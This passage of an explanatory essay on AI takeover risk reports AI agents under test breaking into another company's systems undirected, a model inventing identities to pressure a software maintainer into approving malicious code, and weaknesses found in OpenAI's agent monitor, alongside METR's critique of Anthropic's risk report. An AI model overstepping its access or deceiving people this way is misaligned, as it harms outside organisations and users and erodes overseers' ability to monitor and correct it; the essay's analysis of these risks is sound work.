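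Using machines as researchers also costs money. According to dprkay's reading of an OpenAI chart, the top tenth of the company's researchers by AI use were each using at least $7,500 of AI a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if OpenAI's real cost is a tenth of that, use can't keep doubling like this for long unless somebody pays for it. At present, the people paying are AI companies' customers and investors.

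### Breaking in and staying in

There is much less evidence about machines acting against people's wishes outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into another company's computer systems without anyone directing them to.

The incident counts against an old doubt about the takeover story, that a machine would need a human to point it at a target. It also shows that AI systems can get past the defences of an organisation outside the test. Hacking is one of the superpowers Bostrom listed, and there is now more real-world evidence for it than for any of the others.

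Getting into a system is only the first part of controlling it. To keep its access, an intruder has to stay hidden while the owners look for it, and get back in after they shut it out. It also needs computers to run on, and an agent under test runs on computers that somebody else owns and can switch off. To rule anything, it would have to make people obey it once they knew about it. The July break-in is not evidence that AI can do any of these things for months. An undirected break-in is also not necessarily power-seeking, because a system that takes a forbidden route to finish its assigned task may have no plan for what comes afterwards.

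Bot Mutiny reports that in another test, by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute found no sign that this had done any harm. The model deceived without human helpers, but its plan still depended on one person's agreement, as did the plan in Yudkowsky's 2008 story.

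It is uncertain whether a company would notice such behaviour among its own machines. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor agents working inside the company, and found weaknesses in it as it stood in July. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR had not checked the fixes. A machine that does research is harder to watch than an outsider because its work requires access to the company's computers at all hours.

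Anthropic claimed that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. In an assessment published on 20 October, METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because training had given them good goals or because safeguards would stop them. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

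Limited capability is a good reason to think the models of July 2026 could not take over. It is also the reason most likely to stop applying, since METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their former pace.
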